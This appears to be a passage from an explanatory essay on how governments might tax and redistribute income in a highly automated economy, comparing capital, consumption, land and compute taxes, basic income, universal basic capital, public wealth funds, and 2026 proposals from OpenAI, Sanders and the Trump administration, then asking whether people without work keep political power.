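Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% a year after tax, and output per worker is 100 times the square root of capital per worker. With a 50% tax on capital income, savers need 10% before tax, so they let the stock of capital shrink until it earns that much.

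| In the long run | No tax | 50% tax on income from capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Wage | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Tax revenue per worker | None | $12,500 |

Even if workers receive all the revenue, they have $37,500 instead of $50,000. Albrecht adds that capital shrinks even more when machines can easily replace people. But these losses would take many years to appear. Before savers reacted, the tax would raise $25,000 per worker and wages would still be $50,000. The example assumes that savers' response has no limit, but real people may keep saving even if they earn somewhat less.

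The argument weakens as automation becomes complete, because wages then depend much less on how much equipment people have. The main drawback of the tax is slower growth. If machines earn 20% a year and owners reinvest three-quarters of what they keep, the economy grows by 15% a year. If the government takes a quarter of the owners' income and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to about 11%. After 20 years the economy is 8.4 times its original size instead of 16.4. But the recipients, who would get nothing without the tax, share a quarter of that smaller economy, or about twice the original output.

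Owners could also avoid a tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries that start with equal capital. One raises its tax, and investors send all their new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. If it earns 100%, one year is enough. Robots could also work in places without skilled workers, perhaps even in space. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need international agreement, which may be hard to reach because a country that refused to join could grow rich and powerful very quickly. Mowshowitz thinks large states could enforce the tax if they wanted to, but he warns that a wealth tax in one American state, such as the one proposed in California, would drive technology companies away.

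A flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. But very rich people spend little of their income. In the country with $500,000 a head, owners receive $450,000 before any tax. If they spent $80,000 of it, raising $50,000 a head would take a tax of about 62 cents on every dollar they spent. The tax would also leave ownership as concentrated as before. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances especially heavily, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich may stop dying, and so leave no inheritances to tax.

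Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. But natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that, which is half the cost of the equal payment in the example. Taxing urban land would raise some more as long as people still pay to live near one another.

A tax on compute would raise money and also affect wages. In the earlier example, where replacing an hour of work takes 5 units of compute at $2 each, a 50% tax that raised the price to $3 would lift the cap on pay from $10 to $15. If the amount of compute were fixed, though, its owners would pay the whole tax and wages wouldn't change. The tax would also make AI more expensive for medicine and research, and data centres could move to countries without it.

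*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* considers taxing the workers who gain from AI. In its model, AI replaces some workers while the wages of the people who build it rise faster than national income. To keep replaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate on AI builders must rise at first, but it can fall once their pay is so high that a small fraction of it is enough. To share the gains equally, the rate must keep rising. If one company controls AI, its profits are too small at first to compensate everyone, so the government must also tax the builders until the profits alone are enough. The model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax rate, so these taxes do no damage in it. That assumption is unlikely to be quite true.

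### Cheques, shares or a public fund

As Trammell points out, how a government raises money is a separate question from how it gives the money out. It could tax consumption, for instance, and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays people less as they earn more. With a floor of $30,000 and a withdrawal rate of 30%, someone with no earnings receives $30,000, someone earning $20,000 receives $24,000, and someone earning $100,000 receives nothing. Imas likes that a negative income tax could protect people from the day it became law. It costs much less than paying $30,000 to everyone, but a recipient who earns an extra dollar keeps only 70 cents of it, before other taxes. Imas worries most that, under either scheme, people who couldn't earn a living would depend on whoever was in power.

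Universal basic capital gives people shares instead, which they own like any other shareholder. It takes much longer to help, and someone has to choose the shares. A portfolio of Anthropic stock would be worthless if an unknown robotics company captured the whole market. Each person would also need a large holding. At a return of 5% a year, it takes $1 million of shares to provide $50,000. At 20%, which might be possible in a fast-growing automated economy, $250,000 would be enough. Some people would sell their shares, spend the money, and be left with neither shares nor wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast people could spend their capital.

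A public wealth fund avoids that problem because the government holds the shares for everyone. Norway's fund invests the country's oil revenue in companies around the world. It is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year on public services, which is around $10,000 a person. Alaska's much smaller fund pays residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Both funds took decades to build, and neither could replace most people's wages, but they show that a democracy can own a great deal of capital without running the companies it invests in.

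Imas and Benzell think a fund that pays households directly would remedy both too little spending and too little saving, provided nobody can sell or borrow against the right to future payments. Benzell points out that if the fund paid only retired people, workers would spend less in the meantime, which would make weak demand worse.

### What governments and AI companies proposed in 2026

OpenAI's April 2026 proposals include a fund that pays citizens directly, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, according to The Decoder. The fund would cover every citizen, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory. Anthropic's Dario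 Amodei said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies in particular.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year at first. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, the tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, and those with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations.

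The payment comes from a 5% dividend on $7 trillion, which is $350 billion a year. To pay everyone $50,000 a year, the fund would have to be about 50 times as large. Sanders expects the fund to grow with the companies, and if AI did take over most work, they might grow that much. His office also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. But a fall in share prices would shrink both the fund and the payments. Young companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments.

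Critics told The Center Square that the bill would push AI companies abroad and put American firms at a disadvantage. The blogger Cameron argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the comparison to work. One difference is that an oil field can't move abroad, but programmers can, and new data centres can be built there. A government that owned half of an AI company would also lose money whenever it slowed the company down for safety.

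President Trump became interested in public ownership at about the same time. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no law provided a way to give the public shares in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people a stake before the profits arrive, instead of taxing the profits afterwards.

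In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*, though this is not government policy. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit, which may give them reason to welcome such a fund. If so, taxpayers could end up buying part of a company whose owners were glad to share the risk. The case for a fund is stronger if it buys shares across the whole economy, because nobody knows which companies will earn the profits.

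### Could people without work still demand a share?

A government that depends on taxes from workers has good reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If its revenue came from machines, it would have less reason to do so. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, in which rulers funded by oil can neglect their people.

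Some historians and economists think that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If that is right, people might lose political power along with their jobs. Mowshowitz also expects people to lose political power, because an electorate that neither runs the economy nor serves in the army would have no leverage over the state. Without that leverage, people would receive redistributed income only as charity. Soldiers and police officers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but a robot army would obey its commanders.

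Trammell and Patel think that people could keep their power. They expect full automation to make redistribution easier while democracy lasts, because the government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also argue that people whose work nobody needs can still have power because they could do great damage. For example, AI may make it easier for small groups to make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel don't want power to rest on such threats, but think societies could find safer ways to spread it. They compare this to people going to the gym after office work replaced the physical work that had given them exercise.

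Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, finds the argument from violence unconvincing. A biological weapon would kill people, but it would do little harm to a state that ran mostly on machines. Such a state might see a large population capable of causing havoc as a danger and try to control it. Kulveit also points out that states now depend on people as workers, officials, soldiers and potential rebels, and that AI could weaken all of these forms of dependence at roughly the same time. His reply is strong, because the threat of violence gives the authorities as much reason to repress people as to pay them.

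Pensioners are a better reason for hope. They do little paid work, yet in rich democracies they receive a large part of public spending, largely because they vote. Norway also shares its oil wealth with its citizens, although the oil industry employs few of them. Neither case is a full test of what would happen if machines did most of the work. Pensioners have children who work, and most paid for their pensions while working. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and taxpayers.

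Both cases suggest that establishing a claim before the money arrives helps. Workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes, so workers are in a better position to demand a share of future income now than they would be after full automation. Imas prefers shares to cheques because a new government can stop a payment more easily than it can confiscate property from millions of voters. But shares have value only while the state enforces the owner's rights, so they would give little protection against a government that no longer had to answer to its people.
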